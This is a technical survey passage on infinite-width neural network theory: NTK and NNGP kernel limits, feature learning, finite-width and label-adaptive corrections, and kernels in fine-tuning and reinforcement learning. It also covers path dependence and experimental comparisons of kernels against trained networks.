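Accuracy rises with width towards that of the feature-learning limit. The kernel limits' scores of zero follow from the theory, because their embeddings stay random and the network in effect picks its answer at random from a vocabulary of 71,291 or 142,276 words. These scores do not show how well a kernel would predict words, which is the training task, because the analogy test uses only the hidden layer.

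The second task is a fairer test of fixed kernels. It uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network sees one example of each of five characters and then classifies new examples of them, so guessing would get 20% right. The researchers first trained the network on many such tasks to find starting weights from which it could learn a new one in a few gradient steps. The network keeps its output layer from one task to the next, which gives a fixed kernel some chance to benefit from the earlier training. A linear network with only eight hidden units got 64.5% right, compared with 41.7% for the kernel limits of the same architecture. Wider networks approached the accuracy of the feature-learning limit from below, and that limit was also much more accurate than the kernels of a ReLU network.

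The networks in both experiments were linear with one hidden layer, because the computation needed to find the limit exactly for nonlinear networks can grow exponentially with the number of training steps. The experiments show that infinitely wide networks can learn useful features, but they provide little evidence of how closely the limit describes a large nonlinear network.

### Extending the limit to depth

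Later work lets the number of layers grow as well. It deals mostly with residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. As the number of layers L increases, the total would grow without bound unless each contribution shrinks. Simon and colleagues describe two choices, shrinking each contribution as 1/L or as 1/√L. With 1/L, the hidden representation changes smoothly from layer to layer, while with 1/√L it drifts randomly. The two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, the architecture behind language models, and researchers do not yet know which limit matters more.

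Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, give a proof for the 1/√L scaling in residual networks with one weight matrix per layer. The main difficulty is that the gradient calculation reuses the weights that produced the output, which correlates hidden values with gradients. Once training begins, these correlations persist even at infinite width. Yao and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that their total effect disappears as depth grows, leaving a well-defined limit in which features still change.

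Networks of practical width can behave much like the feature-learning limit. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) measured the singular values of hidden weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along different directions. In a random matrix these values form a continuous band. When they trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, the band stayed in place and a few values moved out of it, much as their infinite-width theory predicts. Networks of width 256 and 2,048 behaved similarly. On ImageNet, which has far more classes, and in language models like GPT, the whole band changed shape. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this change to the large number of outputs and reproduce it in a simple linear model. Their account, in which networks learn a few directions, therefore has its best support on simple tasks, as does the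 Oxford group's match between SGD and the prior.

### Transfer between tasks

Developers often train a network on one large task and then adapt it to others. Commonly, they keep the hidden layers fixed and replace the output layer. The hidden layers affect what the new layer learns only through the feature kernel. In the NTK limit, pretraining does not change this kernel, so the network does no better than one with random hidden layers. Yang and Hu prove that this remains true if the developers then train every layer, or if they replace the output layer with a new deep network.

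The linear network shows that when the kernel is fixed, pretraining doesn't change what a new output layer learns. Suppose the network has two input coordinates and is pretrained on the target x₁, so only the first coordinate matters. The output layer is then replaced, and only the new one is trained, on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 1. This example doesn't show which coordinate matters. A lazy network learns 0.50x₁ + 0.50x₂, as it would have without pretraining. In an infinitely wide network with α = 0.1, pretraining makes the feature kernel about ten times larger along the first coordinate, so the new layer learns 0.91x₁ + 0.09x₂.

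The rich network's inductive bias on the second task therefore depends on the first task. This matters for language models, which developers pretrain on text before training them to be assistants. Even an accurate prior over functions at random initialisation would be the wrong prior for assistant training.

A lazy network can carry something over from pretraining if it keeps its old output layer. NTK training then produces the old function plus the correction needed to fit the new data. In the example the old function is x₁, which already gives 1 at (1, 1), so the network keeps it and transfers perfectly. But if the new target is −1, the correction is −(x₁ + x₂), and the network ends up computing −x₂, which ignores the one coordinate that mattered in pretraining. The rich network with a new output layer instead learns −0.91x₁ − 0.09x₂. interstice made the general point that a lazy network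 benefits from having seen eyes in an earlier task only if eyes affect the output in the same way in the new task, and flipping the sign of the target can turn a benefit into a harm.

### Features as combinations of units

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that the theorems show as much as interstice thought. He first objected that a calculation for one gradient step doesn't show what happens after enough steps to fit the data. interstice replied that the original NTK paper proves the result for all of training, and Wentworth accepted this.

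He then suggested that the important features may be combinations of many units. Researchers who study the insides of networks often look for such combinations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which hidden values vary most. Tiny changes in many units could add up to a large change along one of these directions.

Some combinations of units do change. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, and it moves by order 1. But interstice answered that almost all other combinations barely move, and the relative sizes support this. If 10,000 units each move by 0.01, their movements form a vector of length 1, while the hidden representation has a length of about 100. PCA would be unlikely to pick out such a small change. When Yang and Hu applied PCA to Word2Vec embeddings of American cities and states, the NTK embeddings looked random, while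 those of the feature-learning limit separated cities from states. Combinations of units also can't make transfer to a new output layer work, because that depends on the feature kernel, which doesn't change.

Wentworth also had a broader reason for doubt, which was that he thought experiments showed the NTK and the Gaussian process account for nearly all of networks' performance on their training task. If neither learns features, features would have nothing to do with that performance, and transfer would need a separate explanation. He thought it more likely that people were misreading the theorems. interstice replied that the experiments covered only simple tasks, which other methods already handled well. Mingard's later results support this reply, since training every layer of a small image network improved its test accuracy even when random features were enough to fit the data.

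Linear approximations may still be useful for describing fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular use. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linear approximation during this stage. That approximation starts from the pretrained weights, so its kernel already reflects the features the network learned in pretraining.

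## The view that corrected kernels can describe real networks

Some theorists accept that the NNGP and NTK limits learn no features, but still think that corrected kernels can describe real networks. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, starts from infinite width and adds corrections for finite width, which allow the kernel to change during training. Other theorists let the amount of data grow along with the width, or compute the kernel from a trained network. Developers fine-tune most deployed models from pretrained weights, so the kernel that matters may be the one at those weights rather than at random initialization.

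### Expanding in depth over width

The NTK is an inner product of gradients, so it moves whenever a training step changes those gradients. Let H(x) be the table of second derivatives of the output at x with respect to every pair of weights. A step Δθ changes the gradient ∇f(x) by about H(x)Δθ. For a gradient step on one example x₁ with target y₁, this gives

change in Θ(x, x') ≈ −η (f(x₁) − y₁) × [∇f(x') · H(x)∇f(x₁) + ∇f(x) · H(x')∇f(x₁)].

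Roberts and Yaida call the quantity in each half of the bracket the differential of the NTK, or dNTK. It is zero in a network with no hidden layer, because the output is linear in the weights. It becomes non-zero with one hidden layer and grows with each further layer. In a wide network of width n, it is of order 1/n, so it vanishes as n goes to infinity.

A small linear network shows the size of the effect exactly. Let φ be the identity and let the input be the single number 1, so that the output is f = (1/√n) × Σⱼ vⱼuⱼ, where uⱼ is the input weight of hidden unit j and vⱼ is its output weight. The NTK is the average of vⱼ² + uⱼ², and the dNTK is 2f/n. Under gradient flow they obey

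Θ² = Θ₀² + 4(f² − f₀²)/n,

where the subscript 0 marks values before training. Suppose the network has width 100 and starts with an output of 0 and a kernel of 2. If the target is 1, the kernel ends at 2.01. If the target is 10, it ends at 2.83. The kernel now depends on the label, which it never does at infinite width. Keeping only the first correction gives 2 + y²/n, which is almost exact for a target of 1 but gives 3 for a target of 10. At this width, the random weights alone make the initial kernel vary by about 10% from one network to the next, so for ordinary targets the movement during training is small even by that standard.

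Depth makes the corrections larger, and Roberts and Yaida find that their size depends on the ratio of depth to width. For example, the average fourth power of a random linear network's output exceeds its Gaussian value by 22% both in ten layers of width 100 and in 100 layers of width 1,000. When the ratio is close to zero, a network behaves like its fixed kernel. At a small positive ratio, the kernel changes during training, and theorists can still calculate how. As the ratio approaches 1, the corrections become too large for the method to work. Roberts and Yaida use information theory to estimate the best ratio.

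With the first correction included, a trained network still has an explicit formula. It behaves like a model that is quadratic in its weights,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · Δθ + ½ Δθ · H(x)Δθ,

and its prediction is the kernel prediction plus a term built from products of training errors. Roberts and Yaida call this a nearly-kernel method. It costs some of the simplicity of the infinite limit, where gradient descent and Newton's method (which also uses second derivatives) end at the same function. At finite width, the answer depends on the algorithm.

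The book mainly treats fully connected networks and includes no experiments, although Roberts and Yaida say they checked their formulas privately. The method is also inherently limited, because an expansion around a fixed kernel can describe only weak feature learning. When the output multiplier in the earlier example was 0.1, the kernel grew tenfold, and a first-order correction can't describe so large a change.

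### Kernels that adapt to the labels

*Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that the kernels in the original limits do not depend on the labels. Helias and colleagues describe a Bayesian correction for this, in which the number of training examples P grows in proportion to the width n.

The proportion matters because conditioning on data combines a prior and a likelihood. The prior probability of the hidden representations falls off more steeply as the number of units grows, which holds the kernel near its infinite-width value. The likelihood shifts the kernel toward values that make the labels probable, and this effect grows with P. If only the width grows, the prior dominates and the kernel stays at its infinite-width value, but if both grow together, the kernel ends up between that value and the one that best fits the labels.

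In a linear network with one hidden layer and one output, the calculation is exact. Let K be the table of NNGP kernel values for the training inputs, y the list of labels (each +1 or −1), and Q the average squared output weight. If the network must fit the labels exactly, the average kernel of its hidden units, for a given Q, changes from K to

(1 − 1/n) K + yyᵀ/(nQ).

The matrix yyᵀ has +1 where two inputs share a label and −1 where they don't. Fitting the labels therefore makes the hidden representations of same-label inputs more alike and those of opposite-label inputs less alike.

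For two perpendicular inputs with opposite labels, the kernel value is 0 before conditioning. Afterwards it is about −0.11 at width 10 and −0.001 at width 1,000. With 1,000 perpendicular inputs at width 1,000, each entry of the kernel matrix still changes by only about 0.001. But the changes are positive for pairs with the same label and negative for pairs with opposite labels, so together they double the eigenvalue of the label pattern from 1 to 2.

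The labels also affect Q. When n and P are both large, Q settles at the positive solution of

Q² − (1 − P/n) Q − (P/n) r = 0, with r = yᵀK⁻¹y / P.

Labels typical of the prior have r close to 1, which gives Q = 1. If P equals n and r is 4, then Q is 2. The network's outputs behave like a Gaussian process with kernel QK, so the labels have changed only the kernel's overall scale. Helias and colleagues call this kind of theory kernel scaling. Other theories, which they call kernel adaptation, describe how the whole table changes, and their notes show how the two kinds are related. Nonlinear networks require approximations and equations that theorists must solve self-consistently, because the kernel and the network's fit to the labels determine each other.

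In the linear example, adaptation changes the hidden representation without changing the average prediction, because Q cancels out of the posterior mean when the fit is exact. A Q of 2 only doubles the variance. Adaptation can improve the average prediction only if the targets are noisy or the network is nonlinear.

These theories also show that the prior can determine what a network learns even when the kernel moves. The rule P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S) still holds, with the prior of a finite network in place of a single Gaussian process. For the linear network, that prior is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different values of Q. But the rule describes networks trained by Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise) until the distribution of weights stops changing. Helias and colleagues acknowledge that transfer learning and curriculum learning, where the order of the data matters,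 depend on the course of training and so lie outside a theory of this final distribution. They also assume that test data come from the same distribution as training data, which excludes cases like the video game in which the coin moved.

### Reading the kernel off a trained network

The empirical NTK is the same inner product of gradients, computed for an actual network. Its value after training reflects the features the network has learned. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* describes the "empirical NTK hypothesis", which holds that kernel regression with this final kernel can approximate the trained network even when training was not lazy. Researchers have confirmed this in some cases but do not know when it is true in general.

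Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, asks whether the kernel's leading eigenfunctions match the features a network uses. The first test is modular addition. A network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and 28 and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 29. It has one hidden layer of 512 units with an activation function that squares its input. Lin trained it on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It first reached perfect accuracy on those pairs, and then its accuracy on the rest jumped from 0% to 100% between epochs 75 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

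This test is useful because researchers already know the algorithm. The first layer computes waves such as cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29) for frequencies k from 1 to 14. Squaring their sum produces waves in a + b and a − b. The output layer then combines the waves in a + b so that they reinforce one another at the right answer and cancel elsewhere.

The waves in any one of these quantities span 28 dimensions, counting a sine and a cosine at each frequency. After training, the kernel's leading eigenvalues formed two blocks of 56, with a sharp drop after each. Lin measured the overlap between each block's eigenvectors and each family of waves, with 28 as a perfect match. The first block scored 27.54 with the waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

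The two blocks appeared at different times. The first was present before training. Each input marks a and b with a single 1 among zeros, so much of the kernel is zero unless two pairs share a number. This structure, together with the symmetry of the data, picks out waves in a and in b. The second block had little overlap with the waves in a + b at initialisation. The overlap rose smoothly during training, and fastest around the start of grokking. The initial kernel therefore contained the separate features of a and b that the solution builds on, but not the features of their sum that the network needs to get the answer.

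A one-layer transformer solves the same problem with only a few frequencies, which differ from run to run. In the run Lin reports, they were 1 and 12. Lin computed the kernel for one set of weights at a time. Groups of its leading eigenfunctions scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 when compared with waves at those frequencies, while random vectors scored at most 0.16. The infinite-width kernel is the same for every random start, so it can't determine which frequencies a particular run will use.

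Lin's last test uses Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model with 18 layers. Lin took 1,024 short passages from a set of simple stories and labelled each by the grammar of the word the model predicted next. The candidate features were the top 25 eigenfunctions at each layer, computed from the gradients of one weight matrix. The baseline was the top 25 principal components of the same layer's hidden values. For each label, Lin picked the best candidate on half the passages and tested it on the other half. The score is the probability that a random passage with the label ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

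| Predicted word | Best NTK eigenfunction | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 labels, with third person the only exception. This is encouraging, but the baseline is simple. Lin did not compare the kernel with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, because the dataset was probably too small to train one. The results are also correlational, as Lin has not shown that altering a model along these directions would change its behaviour.

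A kernel computed after training can explain features without predicting them. In the extreme case, one could take a trained function f and define the kernel as f(x)f(x'). Regression with this kernel on a single example, labelled with f's own non-zero output there, reproduces f at every input, but only because the kernel was built from f. A kernel can serve as a prior only if it is computed before the training whose result it is supposed to predict.

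### Starting from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning offers a kernel of that kind, since researchers can compute the empirical NTK after pretraining and before fine-tuning begins. Suppose fine-tuning minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. If the model stays close to its linear approximation, it ends up at

f(x) = f_pre(x) + Θ(x, X) (Θ + (λ/2) I)⁻¹ (y − f_pre(X)),

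where f_pre is the pretrained function and Θ is the NTK at the pretrained weights. This is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process centred on f_pre, with Θ as its kernel and noise variance λ/2. The relevant prior would then be a distribution around the pretrained model.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning is this close to linear. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They phrased each task as a blank to fill in. For example, they followed a film review with "It was" and a blank, and the model chose between "great" and "terrible". The kernel consistently performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks. On eight of them, training also looked lazy, with outputs near the linear approximation and a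 kernel that changed little.

These counts depend on thresholds that the researchers chose. The kernel "solved" a task if it reached 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. The linear approximation passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed by an average relative distance of less than 2, so a kernel whose entries all doubled would pass. The accuracies are more informative. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning got 89.0% on one set of film reviews and the kernel got 88.3%. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was little more than a colon, fine-tuning got 80.3% and the kernel got 56.0%.

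Malladi and colleagues explain why the prompt matters by proving that if a pretrained model comes to solve the prompted task perfectly as its width grows, fine-tuning on that task is lazy. This fits Chizat's criterion that training is lazy when the initial output is close to the target. But the theory does not guarantee lazy training when the target behaviour is one that the pretrained model rarely shows. It also does not account for the kernel's poor performance on two tasks about whether one sentence implies another, where the pretrained model was already much better than chance.

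Fine-tuning doesn't always stay nearly linear, so later work enforces near-linearity. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add the distance penalty above and prove that the weights then stay within a distance proportional to 1/λ of where they started. Without the penalty, the corresponding bound grows in proportion to training time. Even with the penalty, their bound on the gap between the model and its linear approximation grows with time, and too large a λ can stop the model from learning the task.

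Researchers have measured the kernel more directly in larger models. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models with eight billion parameters using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The kernel changed in size, but the cosine similarity between its initial and later values stayed above 0.99. They used the initial kernel to choose extra training data for specialised subjects such as medicine and law. This raised one model's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points from training on the specialised data alone.

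A kernel can change more than a similarity of 0.99 suggests. By the researchers' theorem, the part of the kernel they neglect could still be 14% as large as the kernel. The change could also be concentrated in the most relevant pattern. In the example with 1,000 perpendicular inputs, the eigenvalue of the label pattern doubled, yet the old and new tables have a cosine similarity of 0.9995.

### Straight lines in reinforcement learning

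Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model earns reward if a program confirms its answer, for example to a maths problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tracked individual weights during this training in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For most weights, a straight line in time accounted for more than 70% of the variation over the run. The typical figure for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, was about 40%. By repeatedly extending the lines, the researchers needed only 180 training steps to match the maths score that ordinary training reached in 1,100. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that the weight changes lie close to a single direction and can be extrapolated from early training.

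A network's weights can move in a straight line over time even when the network is outside the lazy regime. For example, if a network computes u × v and both weights rise steadily from 1 to 2, the output rises from 1 to 4 and the NTK, u² + v², rises from 2 to 8. Conversely, lazy training on squared error isn't linear in time, because it slows down exponentially as it approaches the targets. Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that the log-probabilities of words changed almost linearly over time, and that second-order effects within a representative layer were small. Both findings are better evidence of laziness than the straight paths of the weights, but the paper's theoretical explanation assumes the lazy regime and so can't be evidence for it.

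The empirical NTK is also useful for describing reinforcement learning without assuming lazy training. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* writes the effect of one training step as a sum over the model's sampled responses, weighted by reward and by the kernel between each response and the text of interest. The 2026 paper splits that kernel into a part from the similarity of the final hidden representations and a part from the gradients of those representations, much as the NTK of a network with one hidden layer splits into k₁(u) and u k₀(u). The formula is accurate for any sufficiently small step because it uses the kernel at the current weights. Predicting a whole run with it would require knowing how the kernel changes during training.

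### Path dependence

Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes low path dependence, meaning that the details and order of training hardly affect the finished model. Path dependence covers several questions that could have different answers: whether repeated runs differ only by chance or fall into distinct groups that remain stable as training continues, whether the effects of an early intervention last, and whether a model examined halfway through training resembles the finished one.

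If path dependence is high, safety researchers may be able to rely later on checks and corrections they made while a model was still simple, but two laboratories with slightly different methods could get models with different goals. If path dependence is low, early checks and corrections may not last, because late training may erase the structures that formed early.

Evidence on whether training is path dependent is mixed. Language models of many sizes suddenly form induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence, at about the same point in training, which suggests low path dependence. But reinforcement learning often gives quite different results with different random seeds, and so can fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset. Pretraining can also leave a small model worse at learning a large new dataset than a model that starts from random weights. Low path dependence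 is especially hard to establish because researchers must show that two models behave alike on essentially all inputs.

A fixed kernel has almost no path dependence. Every gradient step on a training input xᵢ adds some multiple of Θ(x, xᵢ) to the function, so after any number of steps the network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + c₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + cₘΘ(x, xₘ).

If the network ends by fitting all m examples exactly, those m conditions determine the m coefficients, provided the kernel table is invertible. The coefficients then don't depend on the order of the examples, the batch size or the learning rate. Wrong labels early in training don't affect them either, as long as the network ends by fitting the right ones.

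Two parts of a network's history still affect its final function. One is the starting function f₀, which differs between random initialisations. The other is training on inputs that are later dropped. In the earlier example with training points at 0° and 90°, a network that starts at zero ends with an output of 0.393 at 30°. If it first learns a target of −1 at 30° and then trains only on the original two points, its output there ends at 0.156, because the first stage added a multiple of Θ(x, 30°) that later training only partly cancels. The argument also requires plain gradient steps. Adam rescales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients, so the order of training can matter even if the kernel stays fixed.

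When the kernel changes during training, early examples can change the features available for later ones, and the argument no longer applies. Pretraining and fine-tuning could therefore differ sharply in their path dependence. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) finds that repeated reinforcement-learning runs from the same pretrained model follow nearly the same course on the measures it tracks, and that any differences in outcome are between pretrained models. A fixed kernel around the pretrained weights, with f_pre in the role of f₀, would produce this pattern, but so would strongly nonlinear training that happened to be insensitive to its random seed. Under either explanation, the differences came from pretraining, the stage for which a fixed kernel is least plausible.

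## How kernels and trained networks compare in experiments

If kernel regression with a fixed kernel learns much the same functions as a trained network, the two should be about equally accurate on the same data. Researchers have compared them on photographs since 2019, when they found a practical way to compute the NTK of a deep convolutional network exactly. The kernels' accuracy is usually within several percentage points of the networks' and sometimes higher. On some artificial targets, however, a network needs far fewer examples than any fixed kernel.

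### Accuracy on photographs

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, computed the NTK for convolutional networks of several depths and trained the matching finite networks with plain SGD on squared error. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, so guessing gets 10% right. Their best kernel, for 11 layers, got 77.4% of the test images right, about ten points more than the previous best fixed kernel. The matching 11-layer network got 82.9%.

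Both used global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image before the output layer. Pooling raised the kernels' accuracy by 6 to 13 points and the networks' by 4 to 21, depending on depth. With pooling, the kernel's accuracy rose from 70.5% at 3 layers to 77.4% at 11. Without pooling, the network's accuracy rose from 60.0% at 3 layers to 75.6% at 21, while the kernel's stayed between 64% and 66%. At 3 layers, the kernel was more accurate than the network with or without pooling, although the 3-layer network without pooling never fitted all its training data.

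In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues added the NNGP to the comparison. They trained their basic networks on squared error with a small learning rate and no regularisation.

| Architecture | Trained network | NTK | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.3% | 58.6% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 66.8% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

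The kernels have an advantage here because kernel regression averages out the random starting function. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks, the average performed as well as the kernel. Averages of networks with pooling layers clearly beat the corresponding kernels.

Training settings mattered as much as the choice between network and kernel. Weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping raised the unpooled convolutional network from 60.7% to 77.5%, well past both kernels. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while the usual penalty in NTK regression holds them near their starting values, so a network trained with weight decay no longer corresponds to NTK regression, even when it is wide. The same settings brought the fully connected network only to 55.4%, or to 59.0% with cross-entropy instead of squared error, about level with the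 kernels.

The NNGP usually did at least as well as the NTK, including on photographs of clothing and on a harder dataset with 100 classes. This casts some doubt on the idea that the NTK captures what training adds, because the NNGP describes networks whose hidden layers keep their random weights.

Preprocessing the images to reduce correlations between pixels raised the accuracy of both pooled kernels to about 83%, within one or two points of the networks. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images raised the NNGP to 84.8%. Another group's kernel had reached 89.8%, but it doesn't correspond to any finite network, and its designers tuned it on the test set. These figures date from 2020. Computing one pooled kernel for CIFAR-10 took about 1,200 GPU-hours, so Lee and colleagues concentrated on a single dataset.

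Linearised finite networks are a poor substitute for the exact kernel. After more than ten million training steps, a linearised pooled network had fitted less than 90% of its training images and classified only about 70% of the test images correctly. Pooling makes the largest eigenvalues so much bigger than the rest that gradient descent hardly learns the patterns with smaller eigenvalues. The lazy image network of Chizat and colleagues made slow progress for a similar reason.

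### A target that fixed kernels learn slowly

On photographs, then, neither side wins consistently. For some other targets, theorists can prove that networks have an advantage. Take inputs with 30 coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random, and the target

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

This is a staircase function, because each term adds one coordinate to the term before. The other 27 coordinates are irrelevant, but the learner isn't given that information.

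Kernel regression on m training inputs a₁, …, aₘ always predicts with a weighted sum of the m functions K(x, a₁), …, K(x, aₘ), and the labels affect only the weights. The 4,060 products of three coordinates are perpendicular to one another, meaning that the product of any two averages zero over all inputs. Since m functions span at most m dimensions, the shares of the 4,060 products that they can reproduce add up to at most m, so the average share is at most m/4,060.

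The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so renumbering the coordinates doesn't change it. It therefore can't do better on x₁x₂x₃ by doing worse on other triples, as some kernels could, and with random training inputs the limit applies to each triple. With 1,000 examples, kernel regression misses at least 75% of the x₁x₂x₃ term on average. It needs at least 3,654 examples to get 90% of the term. With 300 coordinates there are about 4.5 million triples, and getting 90% of the term takes at least 4 million examples.

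A network can avoid this limit because its hidden units move in response to the labels. Suppose the output starts near zero, a hidden unit has small input weights w, and φ is smooth. Gradient descent then changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to the average of f(x) φ'(w·x) xᵢ. At first φ' is nearly constant, and the average of f(x)xᵢ is 1 for i = 1 and 0 otherwise, so only w₁ grows. Once w₁ has grown, φ'(w·x) contains a term proportional to w₁x₁, and because the average of f(x)x₁x₂ is also 1, w₂ starts to grow. Once both have grown, φ' contains a term proportional to w₁w₂x₁x₂, which makes w₃ grow in the same way.

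With a finite training set, the irrelevant weights also move a little by chance. The mean square of f is 3, so with m examples each irrelevant average is off by about √(3/m). Over 29 coordinates, these errors form a vector of length about √(87/m), which is about 0.3 for 1,000 examples, compared with a signal of 1. With ten times as many coordinates, keeping that ratio would require about ten times as many examples, while the kernel would need about 1,100 times as many.

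The kernel does badly because it combines rotation invariance with features that never change. Rotation invariance alone doesn't explain the difference, because a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights also begins with no preferred axes, and plain gradient descent introduces them only through the labels.

The lower steps of the staircase help the network learn the cubic term but don't change the kernel's limit on it. If the target is the parity x₁x₂x₃ alone, the average of f(x)xᵢ is zero for every coordinate, so the network's early gradients carry almost no information about which coordinates the target depends on.

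Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, calculate what a network can learn in one or two gradient steps when the width, the number of examples and the number of input coordinates grow in proportion. If the hidden weights stay random, the network learns only the linear part of the target. One gradient step on the hidden weights adds a single direction, and helps only if the target has a linear part. Given suitable learning rates, a second step can find relevant directions even if the target has no linear part, but only if it reuses the same examples. So what a network learns can depend on whether training reuses its data, which a prior over functions at initialisation doesn't take into account.

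### When networks pull ahead

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, define the feature-learning gap for a training set of m examples as

gap(m) = test error of NTK regression − test error of the trained network.

Another experiment used a longer staircase, again with 30 coordinates. Its eight terms can be ordered so that each one adds exactly one new coordinate, and the longest term is a product of seven coordinates. After about 1,000 examples, the error of a network with four hidden layers fell orders of magnitude below that of the NTK. The same happened with polynomials that depended on only three directions in a 20-dimensional input.

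The limit derived above applies to this staircase too. Each of its eight terms has a mean square of 1.

| Coordinates in the product | Number of such products | Terms in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 |
| 2 | 435 | 3 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 2 |
| 7 | 2,035,800 | 1 |

With 20,000 examples, a fixed rotation-invariant kernel can learn at most about 1% of the seven-coordinate term on average, so its mean squared error is at least 0.99. Göring and colleagues report a test loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the network with the same number of examples. This experiment matters because the theoretical guarantee is much weaker. They cite a proof that a network with one hidden layer can learn such targets from a number of examples proportional to the number of coordinates, but the constant of proportionality grows doubly exponentially with the length of the longest product.

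On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a wide residual network and its NTK improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples. Göring and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how well each target matches the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. For a convolutional kernel, these include patterns that vary slowly across the image and patterns that involve nearby pixels, and the classes of natural photographs depend largely on such patterns. The seven-coordinate product is one of two million products that rank equally, far down the list of eigenfunctions. A task is therefore hard for a kernel when it matches the leading eigenfunctions poorly, and such tasks can differ from those people find hard.

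When the network was wide enough and its parameterisation allowed feature learning, its width did not affect the point at which it began to outperform the kernel on the artificial targets.

The sudden improvement also does not require gradient descent. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, study an ideal Bayesian learner that tries to recover the hidden units of a "teacher" network from noisy examples. The teacher's width is proportional to the number of input coordinates, and the learner knows everything about the teacher except its hidden weights. As the data grow, the learner recovers the units one after another, the most important first, each in a jump. A unit with output weight v becomes recoverable when

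(number of examples / number of coordinates) × v² / (noise variance + current error)

passes a threshold. A unit with half the output weight therefore needs up to four times as much data. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations agree with it. This is an example of the Bayesian feature learning that Pleiss and Cunningham described, which disappears at infinite width.

### Change in features and quality of features

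The gap between kernels and trained networks reflects other factors besides feature learning. For the fully connected networks of Lee and colleagues, it is about −12 percentage points, largely because of the random starting functions. Weight decay and the optimiser can also affect it.

Göring and colleagues nevertheless use it to measure how useful the learned features are, and test whether standard measures of feature learning predict it. They trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain no pattern to generalise from, so a measure of useful features should differ sharply between the two.

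On CIFAR-10, the NTK changed by similar amounts with true and shuffled labels. On the staircase, it changed more with true labels when there were about 3,000 or more examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and had little effect on the test error. The researchers also counted how many eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel were needed to express 95% of the trained function, but this count didn't distinguish true labels from shuffled ones either. Memorising arbitrary labels can evidently change a network's representations as much as learning a real pattern does.

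A variant of the last measure worked much better. It measured how well the leading eigenfunctions expressed the true target, instead of the network's own output, and it tracked test error closely. But computing it requires knowing the target, so it can't be used to predict whether a network will generalise.

### The optimiser as an explanation

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes that missing features explain why infinite-width models do worse. An infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature that its units could learn. Sernau proves that for any change to the hidden units, some change to the output weights gives the same function, so freezing the hidden layer does not limit what the model can express. Sernau attributes at least part of the gap to the optimiser, because NTK theory assumes plain gradient descent, while practitioners mostly use optimisers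 such as Adam.

Sernau derived a kernel method that imitates Adam and tested it, along with other replacements for the feed-forward blocks, in a six-layer transformer trained on web text. A standard kernel block did worse than an ordinary block whose first layer was frozen at random weights. Neither learned features in that layer, so feature learning there cannot explain the difference. The Adam-like kernel closely matched the block with the frozen layer.

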